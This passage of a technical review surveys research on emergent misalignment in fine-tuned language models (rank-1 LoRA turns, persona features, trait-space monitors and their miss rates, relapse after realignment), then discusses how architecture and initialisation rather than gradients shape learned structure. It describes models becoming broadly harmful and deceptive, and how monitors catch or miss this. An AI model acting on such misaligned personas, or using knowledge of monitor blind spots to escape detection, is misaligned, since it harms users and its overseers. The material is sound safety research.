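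### A turn in a rank-1 adapter

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, made the effect easier to study by training on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. They also reduced the change to the model to a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, attached to the MLP's output matrix in layer 24 of a 48-layer Qwen2.5 model. At rank 1, the LoRA matrices shrink to one column $b$ and one row $a$, so the adapter adds

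$$s\,(a\cdot h)\,b$$

to the residual stream, where $h$ holds the MLP's neuron activations and $s$ is a constant. The input determines how much the adapter adds, but the addition always lies along $b$. This was enough to produce 9.5% misaligned answers with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data.

Because $b$ is a single vector, researchers can follow its path through training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the measure that Turner and colleagues used:

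$$c(t) = \cos\big(b_{t-5}-b_t,\; b_{t+5}-b_t\big).$$

It is −1 if $b$ moves in a straight line, 0 if its path turns at a right angle and +1 if it doubles back. Turner and colleagues found that the path turned sharply within a short stretch of training, near a peak in the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector). They interpret this as the point where the adapter learns the direction that causes misalignment.

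They revealed the matching change in behaviour by scaling up the adapter, which amounts to increasing $s$ after training. Just after the turn, $b$ may point in the right direction but be too short to affect many answers. Suppose answers change once the adapter adds 10 units along $b$, and it adds 2 units at step 200 and 10 at step 400. If its output were multiplied by five, the answers would change at step 200 instead of step 400. Scaling is therefore a reasonable way to find when the direction formed, but the unscaled model may start to misbehave much later.

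### When the answers change

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, used the model's outputs to determine when the transition happened. They compared the distributions of outputs at different points in training using a statistical dissimilarity measure, without deciding in advance which aspect of the text mattered. They then broke the change down using "order parameters", a term from physics for quantities that distinguish one phase from another. Their order parameters are plain-English questions, such as whether an answer is aligned or verbose, which a language model answers for each output. Applying the same dissimilarity measure to these answers shows how much of the total change each question captures.

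*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in that study, and that it deteriorated after the largest changes in style and persona. A change that small could still be harmful. If dissimilarity is the largest difference between the probabilities that two checkpoints assign to any set of outputs, a complete change of writing style could bring it close to 1, while a rise in misaligned answers from 0% to 3% would contribute only 0.03.

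Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed later than the gradient peak suggested. The weights may have to keep moving for some time after the peak before the model's answers change. Dating emergent misalignment by the gradient peak alone would therefore place it too early.

Schreiber and Goldstein compared when emergent misalignment appears with when models learn the coding task. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with LoRA and copies of those models on secure code, and counted a model as emergently misaligned if its answers were significantly worse than its copy's. Only two models showed the effect with both random seeds. In the seven runs that showed it, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint at which they did not differ significantly from their copies.

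They conclude that misalignment emerges late in training, but "late" here refers to progress on the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment deteriorated after that, so the onset came about a fifth of the way through the run. Their rule also favours late dates. With 720 answers per model, a small difference may not reach significance, and a larger test would probably detect it sooner. (The listed steps, such as 8, 12 and 28, don't fit the stated spacing of five steps between checkpoints, so I would treat the exact values with caution.)

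The training data made a large difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, on average after only 38.6% of task progress. The test includes questions about harm and safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to code. When misalignment appears therefore depends partly on how closely the test resembles the training data.

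Other misbehaviour can appear before malicious behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper, scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint during training on medical or mathematical data with varying degrees of misalignment. Hallucination rose 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour in the medical runs, but it also rose in the mathematical runs, where malicious behaviour did not follow. A rise in hallucination could therefore be an early warning in the medical domain but would be a false alarm in the mathematical one. Training on wrong medical advice also directly teaches a model to state falsehoods, so the early rise in the medical runs may partly be the behaviour being trained.

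It is also unclear how sudden the change in behaviour is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models with LoRA on several harmful datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as training loss fell, with some fluctuation. The learning-rate schedule made little difference. This looks more gradual than a phase transition, but the loss sometimes fell very quickly, so the same rise could look steep when plotted against training steps.

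### Why unrelated harmful features grow

One explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap. Suppose that fine-tuning pushes activations by an amount $\delta$ along a feature $d_1$ that is useful for the training data. If a harmful feature $d_2$ has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $d_1$, the same push raises the activation along $d_2$ by

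$$\delta\,(d_1\cdot d_2) = 0.3\,\delta,$$

although nothing in the training data called for it.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect from the gradient and tests it in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss families. SAE features tied to data that cause misalignment lay closer to harmful features than those tied to data that don't. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing examples at random or using a language model as judge to choose which to remove. The filtering result is stronger evidence than the distances, because features could be close just because they have related meanings.

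In this account, harmful features should start to grow at the first step. Nadaf found some support for this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by calculating how much the first optimiser step would change a margin, the average log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the step raised the margin more for insecure code than for the same code with an educational framing. However, the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared, and a first step on ordinary chat data pushed more strongly towards misaligned answers than either. After 375 steps, the runs still didn't differ as expected. Runs on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% answers judged misaligned, and runs on educational code gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

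Another explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This latent activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and was the most effective one for steering the original model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open-weight models amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Adding individual features to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

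Nadaf tested the persona account during training. Before fine-tuning, he extracted a small set of persona directions from the model by having it read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

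These results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens existing structure. They are also compatible with superposition, since persona features may be among those that overlap with the training data. The removal experiment also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it doesn't show that the persona directions are needed only for the broad misalignment. The study covered only one model, after instruction tuning, so it can't show whether the directions formed in pretraining or post-training.

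### Monitoring traits at each checkpoint

A direction that exists before fine-tuning can serve as a fixed ruler. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits. An automated procedure derives each one from a description of the trait in ordinary language. The usual method compares the model's mean activation when prompts encourage the trait, $\bar h^+$, with its mean activation when they discourage it, $\bar h^-$. At checkpoint $k$, the monitor measures how far the mean activation $\bar h^{(k)}$ has moved along that direction since the start:

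$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert}, \qquad \Delta s^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d.$$

Developers can also use persona vectors to screen individual training examples or to suppress a trait while the model is running.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the drift along each direction. For each model, they trained a predictor on four datasets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from this drift. They tested the predictors on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets, and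 classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| SAE with 256 latents | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven directions clearly did better than the SAE, but the comparison isn't a strong test of SAEs in general. Nghiem and colleagues trained their own SAE with only 256 latents, whereas published SAEs often have tens of thousands. Their predictors were also trained on just 156 checkpoints per model, so a predictor with 256 inputs could overfit more easily than one with seven.

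The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs, four triggered the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The checkpoint at which the rate crossed 6% is uncertain, because each checkpoint answered only 72 questions. If all 72 answers are usable, five misaligned answers put the rate above 6%, with a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor as a way to decide, with little computation, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

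They also checked whether the monitor simply detects that training has changed the model. They trained some models on reckless answers to prompts about extreme sports, and others on safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. In Llama and Qwen, the safe data caused 72% and 65% as much drift as the reckless data, but almost no misaligned answers. The monitor mostly distinguished the two by the pattern across all seven traits, which a measure of total drift would have missed.

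### Repeated cycles of risky and safe data

Rao and colleagues tested how robust these findings are by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They reproduced the initial misalignment, and the model then seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky training could misalign the model again.

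This is good evidence against claims that models recover quickly and permanently, but weaker evidence against emergent misalignment itself, which appeared before any safe training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that realigned models relapsed, sometimes within a few steps of renewed harmful training. Models relapsed faster when the first round of harmful training had been longer, so realignment probably leaves some of the earlier change in the weights.

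Rao and colleagues also failed to confirm the internal signs of a transition. The path of $b$ turned sharply near step 200 of the first risky phase, but they found no matching change in behaviour and no similar isolated turn in later phases. The gradient norm's only clear peak within the first phase was near step 200, and they consider it spurious. The norm also jumped whenever they switched datasets, including to safe advice, so a peak isn't specific to misalignment.

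Their case against the rotation measure has a gap. As the paper presents it, the turn comes from a run with a single rank-1 adapter, but the misalignment scores they compare it with come from a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. A turn in one run need not coincide with a change in behaviour in the other. The later phases don't test the measure cleanly either, because $b$ had already learned a harmful direction in the first phase and may not have needed to find it again. Even so, their result leaves us without independent confirmation that the rotation predicts when behaviour changes.

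### What full fine-tuning shows

Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on a low-rank adapter. When Turner and colleagues trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, up to 36% of its answers were misaligned after one pass through the data. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 10% only after three passes.

The sharp turn may still come from the adapter. A rank-1 adapter can write in only one direction, so if training first favours a new tone and later a harmful persona, $b$ has to turn from one to the other. With more directions, the model could keep the first change and gradually add the second. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a related argument about much smaller models, but doesn't study misalignment. It attributes sharp jumps under LoRA to a smooth process that crosses a saturation point in the softmax, the function that turns scores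 into probabilities. It finds the same process at a different speed in full fine-tuning.

Nghiem and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning. Increasing the LoRA rank from 4 to 16 and then 128 hardly altered the direction of drift but raised the average misalignment rate from 7% to 23% and then 29%. A low-rank run may therefore cross a behavioural threshold later than a high-rank one, or not at all. Under full fine-tuning, every run on the two harmful advice datasets ended with 17% to 37% of answers misaligned, and the drift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 with the drift under LoRA. Predictors calibrated on LoRA runs transferred less well to full fine-tuning, and the best missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

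*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found almost the opposite in Qwen2.5. LoRA training on insecure code moved activations towards a misalignment persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it on both secure and insecure code. The two studies used different data and measured different directions, so either difference could explain the conflict. Until someone runs both measurements on the same checkpoints, it isn't safe to assume that a persona monitor built for LoRA will work under full fine-tuning.

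The timing under full fine-tuning is also unresolved. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but had levelled off by step 10 when all the weights changed. Step 10 was their first checkpoint after the start, so they could not see whether the representation turned sharply or moved smoothly before then. Finding out would require saving a checkpoint at every step and, since there is no single vector $b$ to follow, tracking the leading direction of the total weight change instead. Nghiem and colleagues also leave open whether reinforcement learning produces the same pattern of drift.

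## Separating what the gradient learned from what the design supplied

Studies that date a structure's appearance often also make a claim, sometimes unstated, about what caused it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The structure was absent at the start of training.
2. It is present at the end.
3. Only gradient updates changed the weights in between.
4. So the gradient produced the structure.

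The alternative explanation is the design, meaning everything fixed before the run begins, including the architecture, the starting weights, the choice of which weights can change, the loss and the learning-rate schedule. Any of the three premises can fail, and even if they all hold, the conclusion is ambiguous because the gradient itself depends on the design.

The third premise is easier to check than the other two, which depend on measurements, and it is often false. Weight decay, for example, acts on the weights regardless of the data, and it helped remove the memorised solution in Nanda and colleagues' networks. Ai2 also changed OLMo 2's weights without any gradient when it averaged three mid-training runs.

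### Describable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then use each description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped.

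A network that has learned nothing can have describable features because text is already structured. A random model still gives the token "Paris" the same embedding every time and processes it with fixed weights. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "Paris", and a short description of it will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, the descriptions' scores fell almost to chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may also make activations sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

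Trained and random models also differed. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents in random models responded to only one token or a few. The gap in scores was also larger in small models, and earlier work had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The result is therefore good evidence that a high average score doesn't show that training built the features, but much weaker evidence against the claim that training built a particular late-layer latent that responds to many different words for one idea.

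The choice of random baseline matters. Heap and colleagues used both the actual weights from step 0 and random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. The model with matched random weights resembled the trained one more closely, probably because it kept the scale of the trained weights. The first premise concerns the step 0 weights, since the run started from them. The matched weights test whether a structure depends on how the trained weights are arranged or only on how large they are.

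One random network is not enough for a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes applying the whole interpretability method to $B$ randomised models. If $T$ is the score of the explanation found in the real model and $T_b$ the score in random model $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B+1}.$$

With a single random model, $\hat p$ can't fall below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random models. Repeating the whole method on each one also accounts for the size of the search, since a method that examines thousands of possible circuits will probably find one that looks good even in a random network.

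A random network alone is too easy a baseline for fine-tuning. Suppose a measure of some structure is 0.70 in a random network, 0.88 in the pretrained model and 0.90 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model beats the random one by 0.20, but only 0.02 of that arose during fine-tuning. The pretrained model is the right baseline for measuring what fine-tuning added, although Minder and colleagues showed that a crosscoder can miss concepts the base model already has. A researcher can also add random changes to the pretrained weights, matched in size and rank to the changes from fine-tuning. If these move the measure as far as fine-tuning did, the shift is weak evidence of what the model learned.

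### Random directions in the dictionary

The second premise can fail if the measuring method supplies the structure. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version they froze the decoder directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or above.

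On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. Descriptions of their latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 when researchers used a few latents to detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when they used latents to edit what the model recalled.

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting value. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent that has stayed near its random start can therefore still align substantially with a real feature. In the version with a completely frozen decoder, training cannot change the directions at all, so that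 version is the stricter control.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions used far more often than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. If a researcher trains a new SAE at every checkpoint, a latent may therefore first appear when a feature becomes frequent enough for the SAE to pick it up, which could be long after the feature formed.

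### Random transformers that learn to add

A model may be unable to do a task even though most of the weights it needs are already in place. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave two-layer transformers random weights and trained only the input embeddings and the output matrix. They froze all the attention heads and MLPs in between. At a width of 1,024, the models reached 100% accuracy on each of four tasks:

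- adding two numbers modulo 199
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input
- deciding whether a string of parentheses balances

The parentheses task has a vocabulary of four tokens. The models could still do it perfectly when the position embeddings were also frozen, which left just $2 \times 4 \times 1{,}024 = 8{,}192$ trainable parameters.

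On the marker task, the frozen heads behaved much like an induction circuit. A head in the first layer attended from each value to the marker before it, and a head in the second layer attended from the final marker to the correct value. The weights of both heads stayed fixed while their attention patterns specialised, so a researcher who plotted those patterns at each checkpoint might wrongly conclude that the gradient had rewritten the heads.

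The models still needed training to do the tasks. Zhong and Andreas call its effect "subspace selection", in which the trained embeddings steer activations into a few directions where the random layers already compute something useful. This depends heavily on width. At a width of 16, embedding-only training gave 1.3% accuracy on modular addition, while ordinary training gave 97.2%.

The method works much worse when a model has to store information. When tested on memorising arbitrary associations, random transformers scored 4.5% and fully trained ones 80.5%. On a collection of simple stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32, while the best fully trained models reached 1.35. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether ordinary training develops the same mechanisms or finds different ones. Their results show that random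 weights can support an induction-like circuit, but not that induction heads in real language models come from the models' starting weights.

The case for selection is probably stronger in fine-tuning. A pretrained model contains far more useful computation than a random one, so a small change in an early layer could be enough to direct new inputs to that computation.

### How depth shapes the gradient

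Even if a structure was absent at the start and only gradient updates changed the weights, the design still affects every update, because the gradient is computed through a particular architecture at particular weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out this effect for linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly.

Let $u$ be the strength with which a network links some input pattern to an output, and let $s$ be the strength in the data. In a network with one layer of weights, $u$ is itself a weight, and training in small steps gives

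$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{s-u}{\tau},$$

where the learning rate sets the time constant $\tau$. If $u$ starts at 0, it reaches half of $s$ after $\tau\ln 2$, or about $0.69\tau$, for every value of $s$.

With two layers, $u = ab$, the product of two weights. The gradient for $a$ contains $b$ as a factor, and the gradient for $b$ contains $a$. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and

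$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2u(s-u)}{\tau}.$$

The speed now depends on $u$ itself, so a tiny $u$ grows very slowly. From a starting value $u_0$, the time to reach half of $s$ is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

| Network | Starting value | Time to half of $s$, for $s=4$ | Time to half of $s$, for $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0 | $0.69\tau$ | $0.69\tau$ |
| Two layers | 0.001 | $1.04\tau$ | $3.45\tau$ |
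| Two layers | 0.5 | $0.24\tau$ | Already there |

Both networks can represent the same functions, so the differences between them come from how they learn. Depth produces a plateau. For $s=4$ and a starting value of 0.001, the two-layer network takes $0.76\tau$ to reach a tenth of $s$ but only another $0.55\tau$ to reach nine-tenths. The same equation governs the plateau and the rise, so the rise need not be triggered by a separate internal event.

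Depth also affects the order in which a network learns. The data give one relationship a strength of 4 and another a strength of 1, but only the two-layer network reaches half strength on the stronger one first. At time $2\tau$ it has learned more than 99% of the stronger relationship and 5% of the weaker, while the one-layer network has learned 86% of both. If training stopped there, the product of the two-layer network's weights would be a matrix of almost rank 1. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) cites earlier work showing that depth pushes linear networks towards low-rank solutions in general.

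Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, trained deep linear networks to link living things with their properties. The difference between animals and plants explains more of these data than the difference between birds and fish, so it has a larger singular value $s$, and the deep network learns it first. A shallow network given the same data learns all the distinctions over the same timescale. The progression from broad to fine categories, which can look like the discovery of categories, therefore needs both hierarchical data and depth.

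The last row of the table resembles fine-tuning. If pretraining has left $u$ at 0.5, the two-layer network needs less than a quarter of the time it would need from 0.001. With the same change in $u$, the one-layer network's time falls only from $0.69\tau$ to $0.56\tau$. A structure that appears in the first few steps of fine-tuning may therefore have existed in the pretrained model, but too weakly for the measure to detect.

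These equations assume a small learning rate and uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network on one task, but expected the match to depend on the problem. Transformers are far more complicated, so the equations can't predict when a circuit will appear in one. But they do show that a plateau followed by a jump can occur without a special cause.

### Interchangeable heads and ordered layers

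The heads in a layer are interchangeable, so two heads that started with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical unless randomness, such as dropout, separated them. In pretraining, random starting weights prevent this by making the heads different from the start.

The linear model gives a simple case. Suppose two parallel paths have strengths $u_1$ and $u_2$, and their sum has to reach $s$. Each path grows at the rate

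$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \frac{2u_i(s-u_1-u_2)}{\tau},$$

so both always grow by the same proportion. If they start at 0.002 and 0.001 and $s$ is 3, they end at 2 and 1. The data fix the total, and the starting weights fix the split. Real attention heads interact in more complicated ways, but the data alone still can't explain why head 5 became an induction head and head 6 did not.

The same is true of directions in activation space. In the 2018 analysis by Saxe and colleagues, the data determine how the items' hidden representations relate to one another, but the starting weights determine their otherwise arbitrary rotation, and therefore which neurons respond to which items.

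Layers, by contrast, are not interchangeable, because each one receives the output of the layer below. They also differ in the input they receive, even before training. In most language models, a causal mask prevents each position from attending to later tokens. If a model has no residual connections and every head attends equally to all the tokens it can see, the last position in a three-token sequence draws a third of its content from each token after one layer. After two layers, the shares are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, because the later positions have already mixed in content from the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves more generally that, under an assumption about the form of the attention, the share from the earliest tokens never falls with depth.

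Residual connections instead give more weight to recent tokens. If each layer in the example keeps half of the old vector, the shares after two layers become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token now contributes least. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this U-shaped pattern for untrained transformers. If a fine-tuned model makes little use of the middle of long documents, the bias may therefore come from its architecture, although training could also have removed the original bias and created a similar one.

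The architecture can also limit which biases a model learns from data. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments using training sequences with a positional bias at either the beginning or the end. Models with a causal mask but no positional encoding (the usual signal of each token's position) learned the bias only when it was at the beginning. With a positional encoding added, they learned it in either case.

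Specialised heads and specialised layers therefore need different explanations. The data and architecture may explain why some head in a layer develops a given function, while the starting weights help explain which head does. The order of the layers helps explain which layer develops a given function. If we repeat pretraining from different random weights, the number of the head with that function should vary freely within its layer, but its depth should vary less. By the time fine-tuning starts, pretraining has already made the heads different, so a new function may develop in a head that was already close to performing it.

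### Many ways to match brackets

Even the task and architecture together may not determine the structure a model learns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on Dyck languages, which are sequences of balanced brackets. They used two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. The models had two layers with one head each, and had to predict which closing bracket came next. The obvious method is to track open brackets as if on a stack and attend to the most recent unmatched one.

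All the models predicted at least 97% of these brackets correctly, but most did not have this attention pattern. Wen and colleagues compared models trained from 40 different random starts by summing the squared differences between their attention weights on one sequence. The average difference was 2.20 with a positional encoding and 2.27 without one. Completely random attention patterns gave 2.85.

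Wen and colleagues also proved that a model can solve the task with uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. If the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, the contributions of a matching pair can cancel in the average, leaving only the unmatched brackets. The MLP can then work out the answer from those. The models they trained with uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy.

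The differences between random starts almost disappeared, averaging 0.24, when the design restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth in one particular encoding. However, models with other encodings or learning rates developed visibly different patterns. Agreement between random starts is therefore weak evidence that the data require a structure, since all the runs may share a constraint from the design.

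Two models with different attention patterns may still use the same algorithm, because they could cancel matching pairs in different ways. Models that cancelled matching pairs more completely tended to do better on sequences about 16 times longer than those in training. These models were tiny, so the amount of variation may be quite different in a large language model with many heads.

### Adapters as part of the design

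When a model is fine-tuned with LoRA, the effects of design choices can look like findings. Turner and colleagues used a single adapter in layer 24, so on any fixed text the activations below that layer cannot change, and a plot of activation change against depth can only show change from layer 24 onward. If a developer adapts only the query and value matrices, the MLP weights will not change, whatever the task.

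An adapter's rank also caps the rank of the weight change, so finding a low-rank change after a LoRA run isn't a discovery about fine-tuning. It would be more informative to find that an adapter of rank 32 had used only two directions, or that the weight changes in full fine-tuning were close to low rank.

An adapter's random starting values also affect what it can learn first. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a full weight matrix $W$. One step of plain gradient descent would change $W$ by $-\eta G$. With LoRA, where $B$ starts at zero, the first step instead changes the combined matrix by

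$$-\eta\, G A^\top A.$$

The factor $A^\top A$ removes every part of the input outside the few directions spanned by the rows of $A$. With a rank of 8 and a width of 2,048, these directions, if chosen at random, capture on average 0.4% of any given input's squared length. Later steps can change $A$, but at first the adapter responds only to this small random part of its input.

The scale of those starting values can change the timing too. We can treat the adapter as the product $ab$ in the linear model, with $b = 0$ and $a = a_0$ at the start. Saxe and colleagues showed that $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant during training, which gives

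$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{a_0^4 + 4u^2}\,(s-u)}{\tau}.$$

For $s = 4$ and the same data, target and rank, the adapter reaches half of $s$ after $1.21\tau$ if $a_0^2 = 0.001$, but after $0.33\tau$ if $a_0^2 = 1$. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step, so the effect will differ in practice, but two LoRA runs with different starting scales could still give different onset times for the same structure.

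### Loss change allocation

Another way to find out what training did is to divide the fall in the loss among the weights. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, call their method loss change allocation. For a small training step, the change in loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\,\big(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\big),$$

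where each term is the share of one weight. A negative share means that the weight's movement reduced the loss. Lan and colleagues calculate the gradient on the whole training set, even though each update uses only a small batch. Because the loss surface curves, this formula overstated the total fall by more than ten times in one image classifier. They reduced the error to about 0.03% by also calculating gradients at points partway through each step.

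They found that only 50% to 58% of weights reduced the loss in a typical step. In a ResNet trained on small photographs, the first and last layers increased the loss over the whole run.

These shares describe how the loss fell but don't explain where a structure came from. A frozen weight doesn't move, so its share is always zero. In Zhong and Andreas's random transformers, the attention matrices would have a share of zero, even though the induction-like pattern depends on them. Under LoRA, so would every pretrained weight.

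A weight's share also depends on which other weights can move. In the two-layer linear model with $s = 4$, $b$ gets all the credit if we hold $a$ at 1 and train $b$ from 0, and $a$ gets it all if we hold $b$ at 1 and train $a$ instead. If we train both from equal small values, each gets half. The network ends up computing the same function in all three cases.

Lan and colleagues saw something similar in the ResNet. When they froze the last layer at its random starting values, the neighbouring layers reduced the loss by less, but the final training loss was lower. When they instead reduced the last layer's momentum, so that its updates relied on more recent gradients, that layer began to reduce the loss and the neighbouring layers eventually began to increase it. All their experiments used small image classifiers, so it isn't known whether whole transformer layers behave this way.

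How much of a circuit we attribute to the gradient also depends on what we hold fixed. Biderman and colleagues make this point about data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Asking what would happen if the model were retrained on reshuffled data can give a different answer from asking how each example affected one particular run. Similarly, comparing a circuit with the untrained model tests whether training was necessary. Testing whether the circuit depends on the training data would require changing the data while keeping the design fixed, and testing whether it depends on the design would require the reverse.

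## Experiments that change the training run

To separate the effects of the data from those of the design, researchers have to change something and train again. Saved checkpoints can't replace such experiments because they show only the order of events. Suppose a structure appears at step 1,000 and an ability at step 2,000. The checkpoints could be the same whether the structure made the ability possible, an earlier change led to both, or the two were unrelated and the ability took longer to learn.

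Deleting a structure from the finished model tests whether the model needs it now, but not whether the model needed it in order to learn. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) also points out that other parts of a network can become entangled with a structure, so removing it does damage even if a model that never had it would perform well.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

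Some attention heads in BERT attend mainly to words grammatically related to the current one, such as the adjective that describes a noun. In their pretraining runs, Chen and colleagues saw this pattern appear abruptly, shortly before the model improved on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the model should prefer the grammatical sentence. However, across runs with different random seeds, models with more of this attention were not better at grammar.

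To find out whether the pattern mattered for learning, they added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j\in D(i)} \gamma(i,j).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting missing words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks used to fine-tune each model.

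| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, but the scores support a weaker claim. Guessing gives 0.5 on BLiMP, so the models trained under the penalty kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues accept that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned. The penalty also raised the overall loss by 0.25, so part of the fall on BLiMP may come from general damage to the model. An equally strong penalty on attention between unrelated words would help separate the two effects. Rewarding the pattern had no effect on BLiMP scores after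 100,000 steps, so more syntactic attention doesn't by itself mean better grammar.

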